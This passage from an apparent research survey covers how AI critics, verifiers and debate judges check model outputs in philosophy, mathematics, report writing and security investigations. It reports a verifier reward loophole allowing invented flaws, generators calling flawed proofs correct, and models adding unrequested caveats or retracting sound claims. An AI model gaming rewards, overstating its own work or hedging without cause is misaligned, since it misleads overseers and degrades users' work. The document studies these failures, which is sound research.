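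The same example shows why the product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either score alone. One rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. They disagreed about what the critique was attacking, but their products are almost equal, at 0.335 and 0.320.

A critique that says only that a philosophical position fails to justify its claims should generally get zero for strength, since a critic could say this about almost any argument without having read it. Naming the particular claim may earn slightly more, but the score stays low unless the claim is obviously suspect. Giving reasons to think the claim is false earns much more. In the check on scientific papers, a missing experiment can be a valid criticism by itself because readers expect a paper to report certain experiments, whereas no philosophical argument can defend all of its premises.

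The rubric also gives no credit for confidence or for appeals to what most experts believe. It rates "X is wrong" and "X may not hold" as equally strong if the reasons are the same. Applying these rules to an author agent's replies would make it harder for a confident reply without evidence to defeat a valid objection.

### How closely the raters agreed

Cooper rated almost the whole dataset. To see how far the scores depended on the rater, she and three others independently rated the same 52 critiques, and two more people rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements. The raters were not supposed to change a score just because others disagreed.

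Cooper and colleagues measured how far each rater's scores were from the final group average, using a weighted average of the differences across the scores. The gap was 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The later figures overstate independent agreement, because the raters had heard one another's arguments and each person's scores were part of the average.

Most large disagreements arose because raters read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a critique needs. Three disagreements remained large. In one, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating people if necessary, and the critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone holding the position would already have taken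 this right into account.

GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from the final average by 0.17, more than any human rater had before the discussion. Letting models reason at length made little difference. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes was in scoring critiques of an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters scored it between 0.00 and 0.05, because that premise only describes what she believes. They gave 0.95 to 1.00 to another critique, which placed the moral claim in the second premise, since that premise implies that people ought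 to do whatever she believes they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the first critique 0.9, so using it as a filter would have led the generator to repair the wrong premise.

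## Mathematical objections that carry a checkable witness

Cooper and colleagues' raters spent hours discussing how much damage an objection did to a philosophical argument. In mathematics, one calculation can sometimes show that an objection refutes a claim. If someone claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every positive integer n, a critic can reply with n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. Anyone can check this without trusting the critic or knowing how it found the number.

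In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) based a test of language models on this kind of objection. They expect that people will increasingly be unable to check a model's whole answer but will still be able to check a specific claim that something in it is wrong.

### A claim and its witness

Marro and colleagues define a critique as a claim together with a witness, which must be enough for a checker to evaluate the claim. For a question q, an answer a, a witness w and a budget B, the checker returns one of three verdicts:

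Check(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}

The critique is valid if the checker's verdict is "upheld". The checker must never uphold a bad witness, but it may fail to uphold a good one. "Valid" is narrower here than in the rest of this report, because an objection to a real flaw is not valid if the checker runs out of budget.

A critique can make one of three claims:

- The answer is incorrect. The witness might be a counterexample, such as n = 40 above.
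- The question is ill-posed. "How many solutions does x² = 2 have?" does not specify which numbers are allowed. The witness is a pair of readings with different answers: none among the whole numbers, two among the real numbers.
- The answer is too obscure to verify. Suppose a proof that √2 is irrational reads, "Write √2 = p/q in lowest terms. This leads to a contradiction." The witness points to the missing step, which should show that p and q are both even.

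An upheld claim of the first or third type counts against the answer, while an upheld claim that the question is ill-posed removes the question. An answer that survives is called "critique-resilient", which means only that these critics found no flaw that this checker upheld within its budget.

### Eight models criticize one another's answers

In the experiment, eight models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models looked for flaws in each question and its answer, and a single upheld objection removed the question. The other seven models then answered each remaining question, and the model that wrote it either accepted each answer or objected to it.

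After a short debate between the two models, a panel of the remaining models voted on the objection. A unanimous vote was final. Otherwise, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided.

Of 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model, 1,897 were usable, and 1,819 of those produced an answer. The authors accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. The panels upheld 566 objections, rejected 10 and passed 44 to people. These three counts add up to 620, not 618, so at least one figure is slightly off. Based on the final totals, panels and people together upheld about 593 of the 618 objections, or 96%.

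Few critics in ordinary use would be this precise, because each critic here already had its own answer that had survived criticism from every other model, and it reviewed its objections before submitting them. The figure may also be too high because the judges had instructions to treat a concession by the answering model as confirmation that the critic was right. Some concessions may have been mistaken, since models often give up correct answers under pressure.

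The disputed point can be small. In one example, an answer gave the trace norm of an operator with eigenvalues λ as √(Σλ²). The critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm and that the trace norm is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. For an operator whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the first formula gives 5 and the second gives 7. GPT-3.5, one of the judges, voted against the critic even though its explanation described the objection as valid. Because the panel had to be unanimous, an error like this sent the case to a person.

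Marro and colleagues conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. With GPT-5.4 as the standard, the eight models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with 88% to 96% of their critiques. GPT-3.5 had the fewest correct answers and one of the highest agreement rates.

However, the agreement rates probably measure little besides precision. Each model's reported F1 score is within 0.002 of 2A / (1 + A), where A is the model's agreement rate. This is the F1 score of a critic with precision A and perfect recall. Near-perfect recall for all eight models is implausible. More likely, the comparison consisted almost entirely of objections the models raised, in which case it provides little evidence about the errors they missed.

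### A second agent checks objections to conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think may be true but have not proved. There is no answer key to check it against, so a critic has to show that it is false, already known or not worth pursuing. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 each started from a published paper and proposed new conjectures. For each of 30 papers, one agent recorded in a graph how related theorems build on one another, and another agent chose its own method.

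A referee agent then examined each conjecture. It could search the literature and run calculations, and it had a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps. The instructions put the burden of proof on the conjecture, but they also required evidence for objections. A second agent checked that evidence:

| Objection | What the referee must supply | What the second agent checks |
|---|---|---|
| The conjecture is false | A counterexample or a conflict with a known result | Whether the counterexample or conflict is real |
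| It is already known | The publication that contains or implies it | Whether the publication says so and its result applies here |
| It is easy to prove | A sketch of a short proof | Every step of the sketch |
| It is routine | Reasons why settling it would teach little | Whether the reasons hold |

The referee labels each objection as blocking (it defeats the conjecture), major (someone must resolve it before the conjecture is worth pursuing) or minor. A second agent from a different model family checks every blocking or major objection, with a budget of $2 and 40 steps. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked Grok 4.7's objections, GPT-6.1 Sol checked Sonnet's, and Grok checked GPT's. A checker from a different family is less likely to repeat the referee's mistake.

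The second agent can confirm the objection, confirm it at a lower severity, find it mistaken, or report being unable to assess it. A conjecture fails if a blocking objection survives and needs revision if the most serious surviving objection is major. Otherwise it passes.

A smaller budget for the second agent makes sense when checking is easier than searching. The referee might have to try thousands of cases to find a counterexample that the second agent can confirm with one calculation. The advantage is smaller when the referee objects that a conjecture is routine. This objection can also block the conjecture, but the second agent has only the referee's reasons to assess.

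Kambhamettu and colleagues do not report how many objections the second agents confirmed, downgraded or overturned. They also did not run the system without this check, so its effect is unknown. The closest figures come from a smaller experiment with altered graphs. The referee flagged as false none of the nine conjectures generated with the full graph, and four of the 18 generated with a graph that lacked descriptions of how theorems differ. This is only weak evidence that the descriptions helped, because if four false conjectures were scattered at random among the 27, all four would fall in the group of 18 about 17% of the time.

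Three judge models compared the two conjectures from each paper and received the serious objections that had been confirmed. They were instructed to treat these objections as established facts, so they had little chance to reject one that had been confirmed by mistake.

The judges see only the objections that stood, so an objection that the second agent could not assess also seems to be dropped at this point. If no other objection stood, the judges would be told that no serious objection had survived, just as if this one had been refuted. A conjecture could therefore benefit from being hard to check, even though the instructions placed the burden of proof on it.

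The judges preferred the graph agent's conjecture in 50 of 90 comparisons and the other agent's in 29, with 11 ties. A mathematician who did not know which agent wrote each conjecture preferred the graph agent's for eight of 12 papers. But when the judges compared plausibility alone, they favoured the other agent's conjectures in 84 judgments and the graph agent's in 39. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures.

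### A counterexample can improve a conjecture

The generating agents also tested their own ideas. One pair started from a paper on Wythoff Nim, a game in which two players take tokens from two piles. A player may take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. The paper proves that if someone relabels finitely many positions as winning or losing, the pattern of losing positions eventually matches the original pattern shifted by a whole number.

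Both agents simulated a related family of games, called m-Wythoff Nim, to test whether the same was true of them, and found that whole-number shifts did not fit. One agent took this as a limit of the theorem and returned to the original game. The graph agent recorded the failed idea, followed the citations and found an earlier paper in which the shift was fractional. It then proposed a broader conjecture that covered both results, and the judges preferred it.

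### Proof verifiers that have verifiers

A system that writes proofs needs a critic for every draft, and it can train that critic on proofs that experts have graded. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the flaws in a proof and give it a score. A complete proof scores 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The verifier's reward depended on how close its score was to the expert's:

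score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This leaves a loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier earns the full reward for scoring it 0 even if it invented every flaw on its list. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. It judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score, then rates the report 0, 0.5 or 1. The new reward multiplies the two:

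reward = score reward × meta-verifier's rating

A third factor checks that the report is in the required format. A verifier that gives the right score but invents its reasons now receives no reward.

The average rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced these ratings, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training would be stronger evidence.

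The meta-verifier checks only for false alarms. It is instructed to accept a report that finds no flaws, even if the proof contains obvious errors. In training, the score reward makes up for this, because a verifier that passes a bad proof loses reward. Used alone, the meta-verifier could raise a critic's precision but would not catch errors the critic missed. The meta-verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares each report with an expert's notes to check for both false alarms and missed errors, including whether the verifier found the first fatal error. This method requires an expert to annotate every proof.

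Shao and colleagues also used their two models to grade new proofs without people. The verifier writes several reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier assesses each report of a flaw several times. A report is confirmed if most of its assessments agree with it. If enough of the reports with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof receives that score. If no report of a flaw is confirmed, the proof counts as correct. This procedure replaced human grading in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say the grades agreed well with experts' judgement but give no figure.

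They applied the same checks to the generator's reviews of its own proofs. The generator had tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the self-review at 0.24. A generator whose proof failed could now receive up to 0.24 for describing the flaws accurately, and nothing for claiming the proof was correct.

The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. To get these results, it kept a pool of candidate proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. Shao and colleagues did not test a model trained without the meta-verifier on these contests, so the meta-verifier's contribution to the scores is unknown.

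### Reviewing the bug report before the correction

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) puts a similar check inside the loop without training a model. One model drafts a solution, improves it and then, under a different prompt, writes a bug report. The report separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument for it is incomplete. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes any items that are not real problems. It then corrects the solution, and the cycle repeats.

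With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, this procedure solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems. When the models instead wrote 32 solutions to each problem and picked the best, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. In a separate evaluation on a university competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the procedure and 57.7% without it.

These gains come from the whole procedure, and Huang and Yang do not measure the effect of reviewing the bug report separately. They describe the verifier's reliability only from experience, saying that it seldom missed critical errors but sometimes reported gaps that a mathematician would consider trivial, which are the objections the review most needs to delete.

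The generator does not have to comply with an invalid objection that gets through. Huang and Yang encourage a generator that disagrees with an objection to clarify its solution, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper. This is safer than changing a correct argument.

The procedure accepts a solution only if it passes five checks. If a verifier misses a certain flaw 30% of the time and the checks are independent, the flaw would get past all five only 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). But a verifier that wrongly rejects a correct proof 10% of the time would pass that proof five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With 64 checks, even a 1% false rejection rate would block nearly half of correct proofs. Repeated checks also protect less than the first calculation suggests, because a model may miss the same flaw every time.

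### When the checker is a program

A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, is more dependable. But a model usually has to translate the original problem into that language first. *Magenta* (2026) explains that Lean may accept a proof of the wrong statement, and may reject a proof either because the mathematics is bad or because a correct argument was badly written in Lean. *Magenta* therefore still uses a model as a judge to decide whether to repair the Lean code or rework the mathematics.

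A numerical witness can show that a formalization does not match the original statement. The identity (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but in Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero. Formalizing the identity for natural numbers would therefore make it false, and testing it with a = 2 and b = 3 would reveal the error, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.

*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines numerical checks with a search for vacuous statements, such as a theorem about numbers that are both even and odd. These checks caught mistakes that every model judge had missed and showed where the mismatch was. They apply only to theorems that a program can evaluate numerically or to complete proofs. They can also fail, for instance if the program substitutes a value for the wrong variable.

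### Valid objections without a usable witness

A flawed proof may have a true conclusion, in which case no counterexample exists. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a generator tries to prove it by arguing that primes are common enough for every even number to have such a pair. A critic can correctly object that this does not rule out a rare exception, but it cannot produce one. Computers have found none among the even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸. The critic can only point to the missing step, and the checker has to decide whether a competent reader could supply it.

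Models can be too lenient or too strict when they judge such gaps. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), a verifier disagreed with GPT-5.4 about 17 solutions, and manual inspection found the verifier wrong about 13 of them. In 10 of those 13, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that models often mistake harmless notation and unstated conventions for errors.

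One remedy is to write out what each step depends on. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes a system that divides a proof into blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, so that a checker can judge whether the conclusion follows from the premises. *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for arguments that support a conjecture. In one example, an argument comparing two steps of an optimization method works only if both steps stay within a certain region. The system records that condition as unproved instead of assuming it. In both systems a model still judges whether the argument holds, and Long and colleagues note that their audits are not formal proof certificates.

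A false statement can also lack a counterexample that is easy to find or check. Pólya conjectured that, for every n greater than 1, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The smallest counterexample, n = 906,150,257, fits on one line, but confirming it means counting the prime factors of more than 900 million numbers. A checker with limited compute might have to leave the objection unresolved. Mathematicians disproved the Mertens conjecture, another claim about prime factors, in 1985, but nobody has yet identified a specific number for which it fails.

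Some conjectures cannot have a finite counterexample. Under the graph agent's conjecture about m-Wythoff Nim, the number of exceptions among the first K positions grows no faster than some constant times log K. The constant is unspecified, so any finite number of exceptions is compatible with the conjecture. A simulation can therefore cast doubt on it, but refuting it requires a proof.

A critic may also be right that an answer is wrong but give a bad witness. If the critic had offered n = 39 against the claim about n² + n + 41, the checker would have computed 1,601, which is prime. Under the rules of Marro and colleagues, an objection with the wrong diagnosis is rejected and the flawed answer stands.

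To find errors that critics had missed, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of unrefuted answers to the same question. It judged 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%) to contradict each other, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. The rate was 14.5% to 18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. The comparison cannot detect an error that both answers share, so agreement between the strongest models does not prove that their answers were right.

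## Screening objections before the next agent sees them

In Kambhamettu and colleagues' system, the judges never saw the objections that had failed the check. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (Chang, 2026) hides rejected objections from the generator as well. A model that has read an objection tends to answer it, even if it isn't worth answering.

Chang calls the result over-defensive writing. In one case, a model had to expand a project draft into a report for a supervisor. The draft set a goal of cutting average processing time from 14 days to five by 31 December. The model added that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives, though the draft had never claimed it would. The model was complying with an objection that nobody had raised, which resembles the scope creep that Qiu and Gill found in code.

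### Why an instruction to ignore an objection can fail

Chang first had a review agent list possible concerns and estimate how likely an ordinary reader was to raise each one. The writer received the whole list and was told to ignore the unlikely concerns, but one rated at only 10% still appeared in the report. The writing became less defensive when Chang gave the writer only the likely concerns and told it to answer nothing else. Chang does not say how often either result occurred, so the evidence is anecdotal.

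Chang's explanation draws on *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which found that language models give a higher probability to any word that has already appeared in the prompt. Even a random word could become 10 to 100 times more likely, but such words usually started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, so most remained unlikely. The experiments also covered only single words in older models, so the findings may not apply to whole sentences in a report.

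An instruction to ignore something may also be too weak. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, told a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, not to use a particular word. The model still used it in 5% of samples when it was unlikely to produce the word without the instruction, and in 44% when it was very likely to. Naming the word made it more probable in 27% of the failures. In most of the others, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not enough to prevent its use.

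Chang's remedy of hiding the list helps if reading the concern caused the writer to mention it, but not if the writer would have thought of it anyway. One of Chang's observations suggests the second possibility. In a case with no separate reviewer, a later review of the draft produced concerns that matched every over-defensive passage in the report.

### Three separate contexts

Chang's system divides the work among three agents. The reviewer reads the draft and asks questions about it, each on a single point. The filter decides which questions matter, and the writer produces the report in a fresh context that excludes the rejected questions.

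For each question, the filter makes two estimates about a careful reader who knows the field but not the project:

- P1 is the probability that the reader misunderstands or disputes a related claim in the draft.
- P2 is the probability that the reader asks a constructive follow-up question without disputing the claim.

The filter then holds these estimates fixed and chooses a threshold between 0.33 and 0.67. The default is 0.50, and a user who asks for more rigour gets a lower threshold, which admits more questions. If P1 reaches the threshold, the main text should address the question. If P2 reaches it, the question goes to an optional section on future work. The table illustrates this for the processing-time project with invented questions and probabilities.

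| Question | P1 | P2 | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the five days include time spent waiting for customers? | 0.40 | 0.60 | Future work | Main text and future work |
| How will the team keep to five days after December? | 0.15 | 0.55 | Future work | Future work |
| Would delivering the technology alone meet the goal? | 0.10 | 0.20 | Dropped | Dropped |

The filter rewrites each question it admits as a positive goal, such as "explain what the five-day target covers". The writer receives these goals along with the draft and the user's task. The writer must not weaken claims unrelated to the goals, and it need not consider doubts that appear in neither the draft nor the goals.

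The writer's answers must also stay within the available evidence. Chang added this rule because the writer sometimes invented details to answer a question. For example, a writer asked how staff will learn the new system might state that training begins in October. Under the rule, the writer can propose training but can't report that someone has arranged it. The evidence rules in earlier sections apply to objections rather than answers.

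Asking about one point at a time also seemed to help. The writer addressed 65 of 73 compound questions and preserved 40% of the draft's unrelated claims. With single-point questions, it addressed 98 of 100 and preserved 70%. The instruction not to weaken unrelated claims raised that share to 88% and cut new defensive additions from five to none. The comparison between question types is rough, because there were only 201 unrelated claims for the compound questions and 346 for the single-point ones.

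### The test on 25 drafts

Chang tested the system by having it expand 25 business drafts, containing 509 claims in total, into reports of about 500 words each. GPT-6.1 Sol filled all three roles, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash assessed the reports.

| Method | Defensive statements | Unsupported facts | Source claims retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59 | 2 | 80.35% |
| Told to avoid defensive writing | 7 | 51 | 78.19% |
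| Told it need not consider doubts or claims absent from the draft | 1 | No count given | 95.68% |
| Three-agent system | 2 | 0 | 93.12% |

The drop from 59 defensive statements to two is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The difference between seven and two is less certain. If each of the nine statements were equally likely to come from either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The system had a clearer advantage over the ban on defensive writing in retaining more claims and adding no unsupported facts. Chang does not explain why the ban led to 51 unsupported facts. The writer may have invented details to replace the missing caveats.

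The third row casts doubt on the claim that separate contexts are necessary, because a single sentence in an ordinary prompt did slightly better than the whole system on both reported measures. The system's writer receives nearly the same sentence, which may account for most of the improvement. To isolate the effect of separation, Chang would have to give the same writer the same rules with and without the rejected questions in its context. The system can also address selected concerns, which the single sentence isn't meant to do, but nobody tested whether readers found those answers useful.

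Evidence for separating the critic's context is also modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 documents and programs and had a model review the work in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced it. The fresh review had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh review was not statistically significant.

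Chang's results also depend on one model's judgement, with no human annotation. The assessor's instructions refer to the approved goals and the future-work section, so it could probably recognize the three-agent system's reports. Chang also used the same 25 drafts to develop the instructions and to test the final system. The counts of unsupported facts are uncertain because Chang writes that the output from plain requests did not go beyond the source, but the paper's table lists two unsupported facts.

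### Objections that readers would miss

The filter estimates how readers will react and is instructed not to judge whether a concern is true or serious. Suppose a draft contains a budget error that would ruin the project, but only one reader in five would notice it. Its P1 of 0.2 is below even the lowest threshold, so the error never reaches the writer as a correction to the main text. Under OpenAI's rule for code review, the potential loss would count in favour of showing the error.

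The error might never reach the filter, since Chang found that two reviews of the same text overlapped by only about 60%. If the filter drops the error, the writer's rules also discourage the writer from raising it. The filter keeps a record of the questions it rejects, so a person could still find the error there.

The measure of retained claims has a similar weakness, because a writer scores higher for keeping a claim whether or not it is justified. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked when a model was right to retreat from a claim. Models revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They saw only the paragraph they were revising, and the wording of the request varied. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra, the most defensive of the 12 models tested, changed the claims in these paragraphs.

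| Request | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximize the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Make it scientifically accurate | 31% | 6.6% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% |

Mentioning a reviewer's concerns led to the most retractions, which supports Chang's worry about showing objections to a writer. But asking for accuracy had much of the same effect without mentioning a reviewer. Removing objections from the writer's context may therefore leave much of the defensive writing, especially if the prompt asks for a "rigorous" report, as Chang's did.

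Written criticism had a larger effect. When GPT-6 Astra reviewed a paragraph and then revised it, it retracted 25.3% of the claims in one round. Claude Opus 5.5 retracted only 1.2% under the same procedure, so the problem Chang addresses may be much smaller with another generator. Under the instructions, the writer also could not run new experiments, so it had few ways to answer a request for more evidence except to qualify the claim.

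Many of the retreats were justified. Two PhD students compared 58 of GPT-6 Astra's claim revisions with the full papers. They agreed that 48 revisions changed the claim, and that 28 of those changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. All 20 changes to claims that both students considered overstated or contradicted were warranted, and all four changes to claims both considered supported were unnecessary. One of these four revisions cast doubt on whether summaries in the journal eLife simplified research more than other summaries did, although the paper's readability scores confirmed it. This resembles unsupported yielding, except that the model revised the claim in anticipation of criticism.

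The added caveats were less useful. The students checked 60 of them from three models and agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 warranted and three wrong. A system that suppresses both caveats and retractions would therefore remove many redundant caveats but also some valid corrections, and the lost corrections would count as successes under Chang's measures.

Model critics may reward unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues had two models score paragraphs revised to address reviewers' concerns, before and after removing only the unsupported qualifications. The overall score fell by 0.82 points out of 10. Part of the drop may reflect other content lost in the trimming, but the score still fell by 0.41 points when less than 15% of the words were removed.

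By contrast, four human readers rated GPT-6 Astra's paragraphs as harder to read when they had been revised for reviewers than when they had only been polished (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7 for ease of reading), although they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. A loop that revises reports until a model critic accepts them could therefore make them worse for people.

### How Slack grades findings before passing them on

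Slack, the workplace messaging company, has deployed agents that investigate security alerts and a critic that screens their findings. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes how a director asks questions and four expert agents search different data sources for answers. The critic grades their findings by checking the evidence, not by predicting how a reader will react. It then builds a timeline from the most credible findings and passes it to the director, which decides what to investigate next.

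The experts must cite the searches behind their findings. The critic can open each search, read the data it returned and check whether the expert used the tool correctly. It then gives the finding a score from 0 to 1. Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* reports the scores of 170,000 findings:

| Score | Label | Evidence | Share of findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9–1.0 | Trustworthy | Several sources, with nothing contradictory | 37.7% |
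| 0.7–0.89 | Highly plausible | One corroborating source | 25.4% |
| 0.5–0.69 | Plausible | Mixed | 11.1% |
| 0.3–0.49 | Speculative | Poor | 10.4% |
| 0–0.29 | Misguided | None, or misinterpreted | 15.4% |

About 26% of the findings, or 44,000, scored below 0.5. This shows how strictly the critic graded them, but not how often it was right. Slack acknowledges that the review could give false assurance because the critic is also a model. To reduce that risk, Slack uses a stronger model as the critic and has it judge only the submitted findings.

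Limiting a critic to judging the submitted findings could also prevent useful discoveries. In one investigation, the critic noticed an exposed credential that the expert had failed to report, and the director changed course to pursue it.

The timeline is another check because each event has to fit the rest of the evidence. Slack argues that a hallucinated finding can survive only if it fits better than any competing real observation. But an invented event might have no real observation to compete with. A real attack may also seem inconsistent with an otherwise ordinary timeline, so the check could remove a correct finding.

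Slack also separates contexts, passing no message history between agent runs. It warns that sharing too much information encourages confirmation bias. But every agent receives the director's journal, which can include early conclusions. In one published example, the director wrote in the journal that an alert was probably a false positive, then sent an expert a further question about it. The director later recorded that all four experts agreed on a false positive, although the critic noted in its timeline that one analyst had searched the wrong field and path. The alert was a false positive, but the experts' agreement was weaker evidence of that than it appeared.

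## Debate and adjudication: a third agent decides

Slack's critic examines a finding and also decides how far to trust it. A debate can divide this work between agents. A critic objects to an answer, the generator may defend it, and a judge that has argued for neither side decides. This helps only if the judge can tell a valid objection from a false alarm, and the judge is often a weaker model than the generator and critic.

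### Debates with and without a judge

"Multi-agent debate" often refers to a procedure with no judge. In 2023, Yilun Du and colleagues had several copies of a model each answer the same question, read the others' answers and revise their own over several rounds. This improved results on maths and factual questions. Each agent in such a debate acts as both generator and critic.

Later research casts doubt on how much the exchange itself contributes. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) summarizes findings that majority voting accounts for most of the gains and that models grow more confident from round to round without becoming better calibrated. Plain debate also behaves like a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current one. If an agent gives the right answer a probability of 60% before it reads the other agents'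 answers, it will on average still give it 60% afterwards. Discussion therefore helps only if something favours corrections over new mistakes.

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed supervising AI systems through debate, with a judge deciding the winner. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer unopposed. In 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* reported that debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone on tasks where the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on other tasks.

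### Stronger debaters, weaker judges

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debates in which the judge had no such disadvantage. The generator solved a problem, and the critic, a copy of the same model, reasoned about the solution and chose whether to agree. Both could then write rebuttals. A weaker model from the same family judged whether the solution was correct. The tasks were programming problems, competition maths and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from example grids.

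Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing right answers and for recognizing wrong ones. This penalizes a judge that accepts every answer. If 60.8% of the answers are right, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

The columns show what the judge saw: the answer alone, the answer with the consultant's further explanations, the answer with the critic's first message, or the full debate.

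| Task | Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
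| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Debate clearly beat consultancy in five of the eight rows. Accuracy was higher with debate by about 11 points in the two logic rows and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On maths, it was higher by 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair and by 5.0 points for gpt-oss. The other three differences could be due to chance.

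However, consultancy is a weak baseline for debate in maths. All three maths judges did worse with a consultant than with the answer alone, because the consultant persuaded them to accept wrong answers. The gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after a full debate and 0.750 with no discussion. Compared with the answer alone, debate brought a large gain in three rows and a small one in a fourth.

Most of the improvement came from catching wrong answers. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team on the code and logic tasks, the larger Qwen judge endorsed a wrong program in 16.0% of all cases under consultancy and in 8.7% after a debate. It rejected a correct program in roughly 3.5% of cases under both. The critic disagreed with 73% of the wrong programs and 5% of the right ones, so about 85% of its disagreements were justified, compared with about 67%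 for the smaller Qwen critic.

Adding a second independent consultant on the same side did not have this effect. On code, it left the larger Qwen judge's score about the same and lowered the smaller one's by 0.056.

### Why the rebuttals added so little

In seven of the eight rows, the full debate scored within 0.02 of the version with only the critic's first message. The exception was the small Qwen pair on maths, where the rebuttals made the judge worse. On the code and logic tasks where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases.

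Leaving them out is also cheaper. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the critic's first message and the verdict cost about $0.021 per problem, compared with $0.059 for the full debate. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the original program.

A rebuttal might still be useful where the critic is often wrong, since it lets the generator point out the critic's mistakes. But the critics in these debates did not always correct them. One critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a line that decreased a counter, and reported the wrong output. When the generator pointed to the skipped line, the critic repeated the same trace.

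### Checking an objection or repeating it

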